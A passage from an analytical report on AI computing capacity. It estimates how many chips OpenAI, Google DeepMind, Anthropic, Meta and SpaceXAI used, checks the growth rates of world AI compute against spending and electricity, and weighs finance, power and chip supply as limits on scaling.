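Epoch AI's version, which uses a range of prices, also has a median of 1.64 million. The two methods agree less closely for the end of 2024, when the cloud bill implies 506,000 H100e and the power figure implies 384,000. Epoch AI relies on the power figure because using the cloud bill requires guessing rental prices and how spending grew within the year.

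Neither method is likely to include the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to Microsoft's customers. These could add as much as 25% to OpenAI's total, raising it to about 2.2 million H100e. Anthropic pays for the computing when cloud companies serve its models, so Epoch AI includes those chips in Anthropic's total, of which they were probably about 10% in 2025. Comparing the two totals therefore understates OpenAI's lead in the amount of hardware running each company's models.

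### The other four developers

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the five developers that Epoch AI believes have the most computing power. The table uses the methodology's figures, which are slightly higher for SpaceXAI than those in the launch article.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74M | 1.25–2.19M | Its own power figures |
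| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58M | 1.01–2.55M | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19M | 0.84–1.72M | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00M | 0.61–1.64M | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64M | 0.59–0.79M | Company statements about two sites |

The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most certain. According to company statements, its two Memphis sites had 554,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI adds 30,000 to 120,000 for other sites and rented chips, and assigns a one-in-three chance that part of the next cluster was already running.

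Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity starts from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put it at 1.4 GW. Because OpenAI had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It assumes that about 52% of the power ran Trainium2s, at 754 H100 equivalents (H100e) per megawatt, and that the rest ran Nvidia chips and TPUs, at about 977 H100e per megawatt. The weighted average is 861, so 1.4 GW provides 1.2 million H100e. Raising the Trainium share from 20% to 80% lowers the result by only 15%.

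Anthropic's cloud spending suggests a smaller fleet than the memo's power figures do. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud services in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, but it had 74% as much power according to the memo. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. Amazon's campuses in Indiana and Mississippi had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e that Anthropic probably used, which fits the higher estimate, although Epoch AI may have overcounted the chips there.

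For DeepMind, Google's AI lab, Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100e that Google owned and estimates that 69% were operating. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine learning capacity served the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall:

4.98 million × 69% × 46% = 1.58 million H100e

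The evidence on DeepMind's share is inconsistent. SemiAnalysis estimated that 40% of Google's computing capacity went to DeepMind's training. If another 50% went to cloud customers, only 10% would remain for advertising, Search and the consumer version of Gemini, which seems too little.

Estimates for Meta are similarly uncertain, because its systems for recommending posts and advertisements also need many AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that 1.7 million of Meta's H100e were operating and that Meta's AI lab used about 52% of them. It calls this split "vibe-sy" and bases it partly on analysts' remarks that recommendations took 50–60% of Meta's GPUs in mid-2025. Epoch AI also adds about 90,000 H100e of rented capacity, a figure that CoreWeave's accounts help limit. Only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each accounted for more than 10% of CoreWeave's $2 billion in revenue in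 the first quarter of 2026, so Meta was paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year.

### The five developers' share

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million operating at the end of 2025. With a two-quarter lag, only 12 million were operating, including fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips. Reducing their labs' totals to match lowers the sum to about 5.7 million, or 47% of the 12 million. Without that reduction, the share would be 51%. Epoch AI's finding that the five used less than half of the world's AI computing power therefore holds at either lag, though only narrowly at the longer one.

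The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, image and video generators, and other work for cloud customers. The five developers' combined total grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, so their share rose.

### Spending in 2026

Epoch AI's estimates for developers stop at the end of 2025, but Anthropic's stock-market filing gives newer spending figures. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that the company spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter. Spending over the first nine months was $18.8 billion, 4.3 times as much as a year earlier. In November, Epoch AI estimated that computing spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

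Anthropic's computing power has probably grown more slowly than its spending, because it has been paying more for each chip. The company blamed a fall in its profit margin mainly on $5 billion of costlier short-term capacity. Google, for example, agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for such capacity, in the form of 110,000 GPUs. If they are Blackwells, that comes to about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour, roughly three times the price of long contracts in August 2025.

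At $1.50 per H100e-hour, Anthropic's third-quarter spending would rent 3 million H100e. If $5 billion of that spending went on capacity at $4.50 an hour, the total would be only 2 million. Both figures are rough upper estimates, because some of the money pays for other infrastructure.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times its 2025 bill. Press reports of its third-quarter results allow a rough check. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts revenue at $10 billion, and Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion, which together imply costs of about $21 billion. Brockman's figure averages $12.5 billion a quarter, a plausible 60% of those costs.

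Future commitments are much larger. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months. Only the $70 billion is much of a guide to near-term capacity, because some of the contracts run until 2045. Anthropic also plans to lease data centres itself, with $125.2 billion of rent over five years, which will make it harder to distinguish owned capacity from rented capacity.

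A count of chips by user also has to move rented chips from the owner's total to the renter's. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in Memphis in mid-2026, but Anthropic was renting the 280,000 at Colossus 1 and possibly some at Colossus 2. That left SpaceXAI with at most about 1.1 million.

### Research, training and serving users

In 2025 OpenAI split its computing power roughly equally between serving users and R&D, which includes experiments and training, so each had about 900,000 H100 equivalents. If Microsoft's chips for serving OpenAI's models added 25% to the total, serving users would account for about 60% of the new total.

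R&D took a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that serving users cost OpenAI about $1.8 billion that year, or 26% of its reported cloud bill. Most of the R&D computing power went to research and experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. The size of a developer's largest training run is therefore a poor guide to how many chips the developer has.

Anthropic spent a larger share of its computing budget on R&D in 2025. Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for training and $2.7 billion on computing for serving users, a 60/40 split. Its chips differ in price, so computing power may be split differently.

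## Combining the series into a growth rate, with its error

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October, You's analysis put growth at 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Most of the difference comes from the trends' different start dates, so the two figures don't show that growth slowed sharply during 2026.

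### From quarterly sales to a doubling time

A quantity that grows by the same percentage every quarter makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Analysts therefore take the logarithm of each quarter's sales and fit a line by least squares. With logarithms to base 2, an increase of 1 means sales have doubled. This table uses quarterly sales from Epoch AI's January data.

| Quarter | H100e sold | Doublings since Q1 2024 |
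|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 0.92 million | 0 |
| Q2 2024 | 1.12 million | 0.28 |
| Q3 2024 | 1.36 million | 0.56 |
| Q4 2024 | 1.90 million | 1.04 |
| Q1 2025 | 2.72 million | 1.56 |
| Q2 2025 | 3.05 million | 1.72 |
| Q3 2025 | 3.89 million | 2.07 |

The fitted line rises by 0.36 doublings a quarter. Sales therefore double every 3 ÷ 0.36 = 8.3 months and grow by a factor of 2^(4 × 0.36) = 2.7 a year. To convert a yearly growth factor directly:

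doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(growth factor)

For 2.5 times a year, that is 12 × 0.693 ÷ 0.916 = 9.1 months. For 3.3 times a year, it is 7.0 months.

The points lie within about 10% of the line, which gives a 90% interval of 2.5 to 3.0 for the growth factor. Epoch AI calculated its January interval, 2.7 to 4.1, the same way. These intervals reflect only how much the points scatter around the line. If every quarter's estimate used the same wrong chip price, the points could still lie exactly on a line, and the interval would be narrow.

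### Why the stock grows at a different rate

Both headlines come from trends in quarterly sales, which are a flow, but the January article described its result as growth in "total available computing capacity", which is a stock. Sales and capacity grow at the same rate only if sales have been growing at a steady rate for a long time.

Suppose companies sell one unit in the first year, six in the second, 15 in the third and 37.5 in the fourth. Sales grow sixfold in the second year and 2.5 times in each of the next two. The stock goes from 1 to 7, 22 and 59.5, growing by factors of 7, 3.1 and 2.7, so it is still growing faster than sales in the fourth year. The real figures for 2025 show the same pattern, with the stock tripling while additions grew 2.7 times.

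If sales stopped growing, the stock would still rise. With 20 million H100e in place and constant sales of 14 million a year, it would grow by 70% in the first year and 41% in the second, before subtracting retired chips. A change in the market therefore shows up slowly in the stock figure.

### What changed between January and October

Refitting the January data in different ways shows how much the choice of period and coverage matters.

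| Quarters fitted | Chips included | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2022 – Q3 2025 | All | 3.9 times | 6.1 months |
| Q1 2022 – Q3 2025 | Nvidia and Google only | 3.5 times | 6.6 months |
| Q1 2022 – Q4 2025 (last quarter incomplete) | All | 3.4 times | 6.8 months |
| Q1 2024 – Q3 2025 | All | 2.7 times | 8.3 months |
| Q1 2024 – Q3 2025 | All, with corrected Trainium2 figures | 2.7 times | 8.4 months |

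Moving the start from 2022 to 2024 lowers the growth rate from 3.9 to 2.7 without any new data. The longer period includes the surge after ChatGPT's release, when quarterly sales rose from 91,000 H100e at the end of 2022 to 534,000 a year later, a factor of 5.9. Nvidia's H100 and H200 accounted for 88% of the increase. The surge and the slower growth that followed were both real, and both were already in the January data. A single line through 2022–2025 averages the two, so it doesn't match the growth in either period.

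The series also includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from the first quarter of 2024, which abruptly raises the total in that quarter. Epoch AI judged the effect on the growth rate to be minimal because these companies made up less than 10% of production then. In its table, however, they account for 25% of that quarter's H100e. Leaving them out lowers the growth rate from 3.9 to 3.5. The true effect of the missing earlier data is smaller, because the three companies' sales did grow during those years.

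None of these fits gives exactly 3.3. The closest includes the last quarter of 2025, for which the data covered Nvidia's sales only to 26 October and Google's only to 2 November. The missing weeks make sales appear to fall by 60%, which lowers the end of the fitted line. Epoch AI may have included this quarter, but it does not explain how it treated incomplete quarters. The published figure may also come from a slightly earlier version of the data.

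The correction to Amazon's Trainium2 count hardly matters here. It lowers the growth rate since 2024 from 2.72 to 2.69.

The fair comparison is therefore between 2.7 for the period to September 2025 and October's 2.5 for a period that also includes most of the following year. The drop suggests a modest slowdown, though 2.5 is still at the edge of the earlier period's interval.

### A pause between Blackwell and Rubin

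Epoch AI found some evidence that growth had continued to slow since 2024, but the change was not statistically significant. The scatter in the table above would make such a change hard to detect. If an analyst fitted separate lines to two periods of five quarters each, growth would have to fall from 2.7 to about 2.1 for the difference to be significant at the 90% level.

Epoch AI also suggests that the slowdown may be a lull between chip generations. When Blackwell was replacing Hopper, each new processor had 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of the old one, and total sales in H100e rose by about 40% in each of two consecutive quarters. They rose only 12% in the next quarter. The GB300 then replaced the GB200 but was no faster at 8-bit. Once nearly all of Nvidia's sales were Blackwells, its H100e total could grow only as fast as the number of processors it sold.

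Nvidia had recorded no revenue from Rubin by the end of its July 2026 quarter, the latest quarter available for Epoch AI's October analysis. Its revenue for the next quarter included $20 billion from Vera Rubin systems.

The estimates for individual companies support a lull. On the revenue method, Nvidia sold 1.75 million processors from July to September 2026. If all were Blackwells, they amount to 4.4 million H100e, 1.9 times the figure for a year earlier. Google's TPU shipments rose from 0.8 million H100e to 2 million over the same year, a factor of 2.5. The two companies' combined sales doubled, or grew by a factor of about 2.2 if each Rubin has twice a Blackwell's 8-bit speed.

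Growth over the latest year was therefore probably below 2.5, even though Google's TPU shipments doubled in a single quarter. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this doubling contributed to the 2.5 figure. If the slower growth is due to a lull, growth should pick up in early 2027 as Rubin replaces Blackwell.

### Checking growth against spending

The amount of computing power sold must equal the money spent on it multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys. The same is true of growth factors:

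growth in computing power = growth in spending × growth in computing power per dollar

In its May 2026 article on frontier labs' computing power, Epoch AI estimated that hyperscaler capex was growing about 70% a year and noted that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates would multiply new computing power by about 2.2 a year (1.7 × 1.3). The measured growth factor in 2025 was 2.7, which is 22% higher.

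The equation can't fail if all three numbers describe the same chips. Here they don't, so there are several possible reasons for the gap.

Capex also covers buildings and warehouses and leaves out smaller buyers, so spending on chips may have grown faster. Using the January data and Epoch AI's separate price estimates for each year, chip spending in the first three quarters of 2025 was 1.7 times that of the same months in 2024, the same factor as for capex. The factor is 1.84 if every H100 is valued at $25,000 in both years, as in the January table. Epoch AI's later series on chip spending gives 1.6 for the whole year.

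The 30% improvement per dollar is the weaker assumption. It is a long-run average, and most buyers moved to Blackwell in 2025. With the adjusted prices, computing power per dollar grew by a factor of 1.67 over those three quarters, enough to close the gap without assuming any error in the chip counts.

Timing could also contribute, because a buyer may not pay for chips in the same quarter that Nvidia records the sale. An overcount of chips in 2025 could contribute too, although Jensen Huang's figures suggest that Epoch AI undercounted Blackwells.

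The same equation helps explain the slower growth in 2026. Because the GB300 offers no more 8-bit speed per dollar than the GB200, the 84% growth in the four largest hyperscalers' capex would multiply the computing power they buy by only about 1.8, close to the rough estimate of 1.9 for Nvidia.

### Checking the total against electricity

Electricity provides a check that doesn't depend on chip prices in the final comparison. The calculation is:

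energy used in a year = average rated power of chips in use × facility overhead × average load × 8,760 hours

In the January data, all chips sold by September 2025 have a combined rated power of 10.9 GW. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* compared a similar figure to twice New York City's consumption. Both figures cover only the chips, and a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips.

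With a deployment lag of one quarter, the chips in use rose from 4.1 GW at the start of 2025 to 10.9 GW at the end, and averaged 7.2 GW. If data centres ran at 70% of their capacity on average:

7.2 GW × 2 × 0.70 × 8,760 hours = 88 terawatt-hours (TWh)

A load of 60% would give 76 TWh, and 80% would give 101 TWh. Using the year-end figure and assuming full load all year would give 191 TWh, more than twice the central estimate.

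The International Energy Agency (IEA) put the electricity use of all data centres at about 485 TWh in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). AI chips and their supporting equipment would therefore account for about 18% of that total. This is plausible, since most data centres still do ordinary computing. But the test is weak, because doubling the chip count would raise the share to 36%, which wouldn't be obviously wrong either.

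The year-on-year increase is a stricter test. The IEA's earlier figure for 2024 was about 415 TWh, so data centre electricity use rose by about 70 TWh. The same method gives 28 TWh for AI in 2024, so AI's use rose by 60 TWh, or by 51 to 69 TWh over the range of loads. AI would then explain most of the growth. Twice as many chips in both years would imply an increase of 120 TWh, which would fit only if other data centres had cut their use by 50 TWh.

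The IEA's totals are estimates, since nobody meters every data centre in the world, and revising either year's total by 20 TWh would change the result of this test considerably. Even so, the test makes a large overcount of the world's AI chips unlikely.

### Errors that do not average out

Suppose ten types of chip contribute equally to a total, and the estimate for each has an interval of a factor of 1.5 either way, as is typical of Epoch AI's estimates. If the errors are independent, the interval for the total shrinks to a factor of about 1.14. If half of the variance in each error comes from an assumption that all ten estimates share, the factor is 1.35. If all of the variance comes from that assumption, the factor remains 1.5, however many types of chip there are.

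Epoch AI's estimates share several assumptions. For example, its methodology uses one range for Broadcom's profit margin on every recent TPU. If the true margin were 50% instead of 60%, each one would cost Google 20% less, and the same spending would have bought 25% more of each version. Just three products, the B300, B200 and TPU v6e, also made up 75% of the H100e sold in the third quarter of 2025, so the total contains few independent errors that could cancel out.

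A shared error can still leave the growth rate correct. If Google bought 25% more TPUs than estimated in every quarter, the whole line moves up by the same distance on a logarithmic scale and its slope doesn't change. The Trainium2 correction had little effect on growth because it cut Amazon's estimated deliveries by similar proportions in both years, 40% for 2024 and 45% for 2025.

An error that changes over time distorts the growth rate. Epoch AI's model estimates were 8% above Huang's figures for Hopper chips and 15% below them for Blackwell chips, so its estimates went from too high to too low as Nvidia switched from Hopper to Blackwell. In the model, Nvidia's sales in H100e grew by a factor of 2.9 between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025. Adjusting both generations to match Huang's totals raises that to 3.6, assuming the errors were spread evenly over each generation's sales.

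Nearly all of Nvidia's sales since late 2025 have been Blackwells, so the same undercount would affect every quarter in that period and hardly change the growth rate. If Huang's figures are right, growth in 2025 was faster, and the slowdown in 2026 has been sharper, than the published series shows.

### Judging a published growth rate

- Find out whether the figure describes sales, the total stock or the largest single site. Epoch AI's seven-month doubling for the largest data centre is the same length as January's for world sales, but it measures something else.
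- Check the unit, since Li found much faster growth in capacity to run AI agents than in 8-bit computing power.
- Refit the trend from a later starting year. If the result changes by more than the stated interval, one growth rate doesn't describe the whole period.
- Look for designers that join the data partway through, and for an incomplete first or last quarter.
- Read how the analyst calculated the interval. One based only on scatter leaves out errors in prices, margins and product mix.
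- Before comparing two headlines, calculate both growth rates over the same dates and with the same version of the data.
- Compare the result with spending, electricity or component supply, using a source that the original estimate did not rely on.

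## What the series imply for the pace of AI scaling

The computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown half as fast since 2024. Training compute can grow faster than the chip supply if developers run their chips for longer or take a larger share of the world's supply, but both have limits.

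### Training runs and the world's chips

| Measure | Growth a year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training of leading language models | 5 times | Since 2020 |
| Training of all notable AI models | 4.3 times | Since 2010 |
| OpenAI's computing power | About 4 times | 2023–2025 |
| Largest single site | 3.3 times | August 2024 – June 2026 |
| Chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | Since 2024 |

Training compute is the total number of operations (FLOP) in a training run, so it depends on how long the run lasts as well as on the chips. Epoch AI found that leading runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. The computing power used for them has therefore grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year (5 ÷ 1.4).

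Runs can't keep getting longer, because a company that starts later can use better algorithms and chips. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware gives 1.35 times as much performance per dollar each year, the best length is:

1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Epoch AI expects leading developers to reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Training compute would then grow by a factor of 3.6 a year unless developers added chips faster.

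OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Our World in Data. If the chips ran for 100 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak, OpenAI needed about 275,000 H100s, or 1.7% of those operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The world's chip supply therefore does not yet directly limit the size of a single run. A developer's own budget matters more, and it also has to cover experiments and serving users.

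The trend of fivefold growth per year is less certain for the past year. The previous record in Epoch AI's data was Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. From Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra, the record grew by a factor of only 1.7 a year. But about half of all notable models have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so larger training runs may be missing.

### Taking a larger share

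A group of developers that grows faster than the world total takes up more of it each year:

share after *t* years = starting share × (developers' growth ÷ world growth)^*t*

In its May article, Epoch AI supposed that the top two developers start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, reaching 41% after two and a half years (0.20 × 1.333^2.5) and 84% after five, which Epoch AI rounds to 80%. Within six years they would need all of the world's AI computing power.

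The illustration's starting point is about right. On Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic had 18% of operating chips at the end of 2025, up from roughly 12% a year earlier. Their share therefore grew by about half, faster than in the illustration.

The growth rates need updating. Li found that the world's computing power grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, so the developers would use up the remaining supply sooner if they were still quadrupling their own computing power each year. They may now be growing more slowly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have faced higher rental prices. The table shows how sensitive the result is to these growth rates.

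| Assumption | Developers' growth | World growth | Years from 20% to 40% | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's illustration | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| World growth updated | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Developers grow as fast as their spending | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Same, but computing costs 20% more each year | 2.9 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 12.1 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic beyond 2026, since new chips normally make computing cheaper. Forecasts of power capacity also support faster growth. Epoch AI cites third-party forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026. Their combined capacity would be about a third of the rough world estimate of 34 GW, although that estimate could be wrong by half.

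OpenAI's plans imply that growth in its computing capacity will slow. It had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and told investors that it aimed for 30 GW by 2030, according to 龙, in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. If its "low double-digit" target for 2027 means 12 GW, its capacity would grow 2.5 times a year until then and less than 1.4 times a year from 2028 to 2030. More efficient chips would make computing power grow faster than capacity in gigawatts, but probably not fast enough to keep it growing fourfold a year.

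The two companies also can't take every chip. Google and Meta need many of theirs for advertising and recommendations, and other developers are growing too. The five largest developers together already had 38% of operating chips at the end of 2025. At the illustration's growth rates, their share would reach 80% in 2.6 years.

Once the leaders can't increase their share, they can grow only as fast as the world total. Sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require the whole industry to speed up. If performance per dollar keeps improving 49% a year, capex would have to grow 2.7-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.49). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, when it would equal around 6% of the world's current output.

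### Finance

Anthropic announced a $50 billion construction programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced almost $50 billion of debt from outside lenders for the programme. The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 GW of TPU racks. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the racks in about 16 stages and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, and the racks serve as collateral.

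| Debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backing | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6.0B | Treasury yield + 1 point | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24.0B | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5B | 8.5% | No | Last |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Broadcom would also cover the remaining losses on the A1 and A2 debt, up to a reported $29 billion. Lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more for the B debt than for the A2 debt. Broadcom's guarantee accounts for only part of that difference, because the B lenders are also repaid last. At an average interest rate of about 6%, repaying all the debt over the lease would cost Anthropic roughly $8 billion a year.

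Lenders also put up $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The financing works out at $10.6 billion per gigawatt, close to the $12 billion that Epoch AI normally assumes for construction.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers. This is reasonable for deals of this size, particularly since lenders arranged much of the debt before Anthropic's revenue surged, but it is less well supported for much larger deals. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW through 2028. With the same proportion of backing, that would require about $600 billion of guarantees, equal to nearly seven years of Broadcom's AI revenue at the rate it forecast for late 2026.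 Other companies would have to share the risk, or lenders would have to accept more debt like the B notes.

The market has kept growing so far. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Broadcom was backing a $63 billion chip deal by November.

Anthropic's third-quarter results were less reassuring, but the rise in its computing costs as a share of revenue is better evidence of a chip shortage than of a shortage of money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company returned to an operating loss on revenue of $17 billion. Computing and infrastructure took 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). That bill includes the $5 billion of costlier short-term capacity. If Anthropic had bought this capacity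 at long-contract prices, which are about a third as high, the whole bill would have been about 39% of revenue.

Later payments are a bigger risk. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that about $448 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due before the end of 2030. That averages about $105 billion a year, against current revenue of $68 billion a year. If computing stayed at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $180 billion a year to cover these payments. The company warns in its filing that it needs significant revenue growth to meet its obligations, and much of its revenue comes from customers without long-term contracts. Some of its own commitments are also flexible; for example, either side can cancel the SpaceX rental with 90 days' notice, according to 龙.

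Some in the industry already consider money the main constraint. The Information makes that argument when introducing a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. It combines Jensen Huang's estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt with a McKinsey projection of 156 GW of demand by 2030, and puts total investment at almost $7 trillion. The three companies rent out chips and have less cash than the hyperscalers, so they would notice a shortage of capital first. But the hyperscalers' capex has also caught up with their operating cash flow, which makes the whole industry more dependent on lenders.

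### Can revenue pay for it?

Better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, which developers use to build better models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. It had tripled in 2024 and grown more than fourfold in 2025. The 2026 total is somewhat inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share.

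In the earlier accounting example, each dollar of hardware earned 30 cents of rent a year. At that rate, if AI companies spend 58% of revenue on computing, $200 billion of revenue can pay the rent on roughly $390 billion of hardware. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. Buyers spent about $355 billion on AI chips from 2023 to 2025, so revenue is now roughly enough to pay the rent on those chips, even before counting what Google and Meta earn from better advertising. It isn't yet enough to cover 2026 purchases as well, and each further $1 trillion of hardware would need about $520 billion more in annual revenue.

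Two more years of threefold growth would supply that. You and Bye note, though, that growth may have slowed during 2026. Revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter, then took about four months to double again. They add that if the two companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. Growth must slow before then unless AI greatly accelerates economic growth. Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion about capex. Once the leaders can no longer gain share, fourfold growth in computing power could continue only if AI made the economy grow much faster.

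### Power and grid connections

Epoch AI estimates that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, but power can delay a project. 龙 lists grid connections, permits, local opposition and parts shortages as obstacles to Anthropic's 14.8 GW of recent deals.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects these problems to be manageable. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a second-hand summary, he thinks gas turbines, restarted nuclear plants and grid upgrades can supply about 20 GW a year in the United States, and that logic chips and memory will be the main limits by 2030.

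His figure is enough for 2026 but may soon fall short. The chips Nvidia sells in 2026 need about 16 GW of IT power, of which about 12 GW would be in the United States if three quarters of the chips go there. If chip sales keep growing 2.5 times a year and computing performance per megawatt improves 43% a year, the power needed for new chips grows 1.75 times a year. Nvidia's US customers alone would then need 21 GW of new capacity in 2027 and 37 GW in 2028. A large efficiency gain from Nvidia's Rubin chips would delay any shortfall, as would building more data centres abroad.

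Spreading the load across sites also helps operators get enough power. Epoch AI estimates that AI's power demand is split about equally among training, experiments and inference. Inference doesn't need one enormous site, so operators can run it wherever a grid has spare capacity.

### Chip output

Chips are the clearest limit on AI scaling in late 2026. Advanced wafers may be the hardest part of chip supply to expand, because ASML plans to raise its output of extreme ultraviolet machines by only about 30% a year.

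AI chips have so far avoided that limit by taking a larger share of wafers, just as leading developers have outgrown the world's supply by taking a larger share of it. AI chips used about 10% of advanced logic wafers in 2025. If their wafer use doubles every year while the total grows 30%, their share grows by a factor of 1.54 a year and reaches half in 3.7 years, around 2029. By then, phone and PC makers would have given up a great deal of capacity. Further growth would have to come from new factories and more computing power per wafer.

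Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth in the world's AI computing power will slow from about 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of these machines. A slowdown is plausible, but 1.25 looks low. If the figure refers to the total stock and growth slows steadily, companies would add less computing power in 2031 than in 2030. For that to happen, chip sales would have to fall or chip performance would have to stall. Slow factory expansion alone would not be enough.

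Chip supply is likely to matter more than finance to the pace of AI scaling in 2027. Power could become as important as chip supply by 2028. If AI revenue disappoints, finance could quickly become more important than either, because lenders can withdraw faster than companies can build factories.

### What slower growth would do to AI progress

The case for expecting slower progress starts with the historical record. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 Epoch AI study, attributes a significant part of AI's performance gains to more computing power and describes the improvements from scaling as consistent and predictable.

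Recent data don't fit a simple version of this. Growth in chip sales has slowed sharply since 2023. But the best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. In November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which was above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

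The leading developers' computing power kept growing about fourfold a year through the slowdown, as their share of the total rose. These results therefore don't show that AI progress can continue without more computing power. That will be tested when the leading developers' computing power stops growing so fast.

Better algorithms could make up for some of the loss. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three a year, with an interval from two to six. Multiplying this factor by the growth in training compute gives the growth in "effective compute". The table shows how long a 1,000-fold increase would take.

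| Case | Training compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years to 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend | 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 2.6 |
| Only training compute slows | 2.5 times | 3 times | 7.5 times | 3.4 |
| Algorithms slow too | 2.5 times | 1.9 times | 4.7 times | 4.5 |
| Algorithms make up the difference | 2.5 times | 6 times | 15 times | 2.6 |

If index scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, the annual gain would fall from 14 points to about 10 in the second row and 8 in the third. Halving the growth factor for training compute would therefore delay a milestone by about a year, or about two years if algorithmic progress also slowed.

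The third row represents the argument that research needs computing power. Researchers have to test new algorithms, often at large scale, and experiments use about as much computing power as training does. In this row, algorithmic progress is assumed to slow in proportion to the logarithmic growth rate of computing power. Nobody has measured that relationship well, because research budgets, staff and computing power have all grown together.

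AI-assisted research could produce the fourth row. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was recently doubling about every month. This figure doesn't measure how many discoveries result. Growth that fast also can't continue for long, since it would multiply use by 4,096 in a year, and the agents run on the same scarce chips as experiments. To offset the slowdown completely, the rate of algorithmic progress would have to double from three times a year to six, the top of Epoch AI's range.

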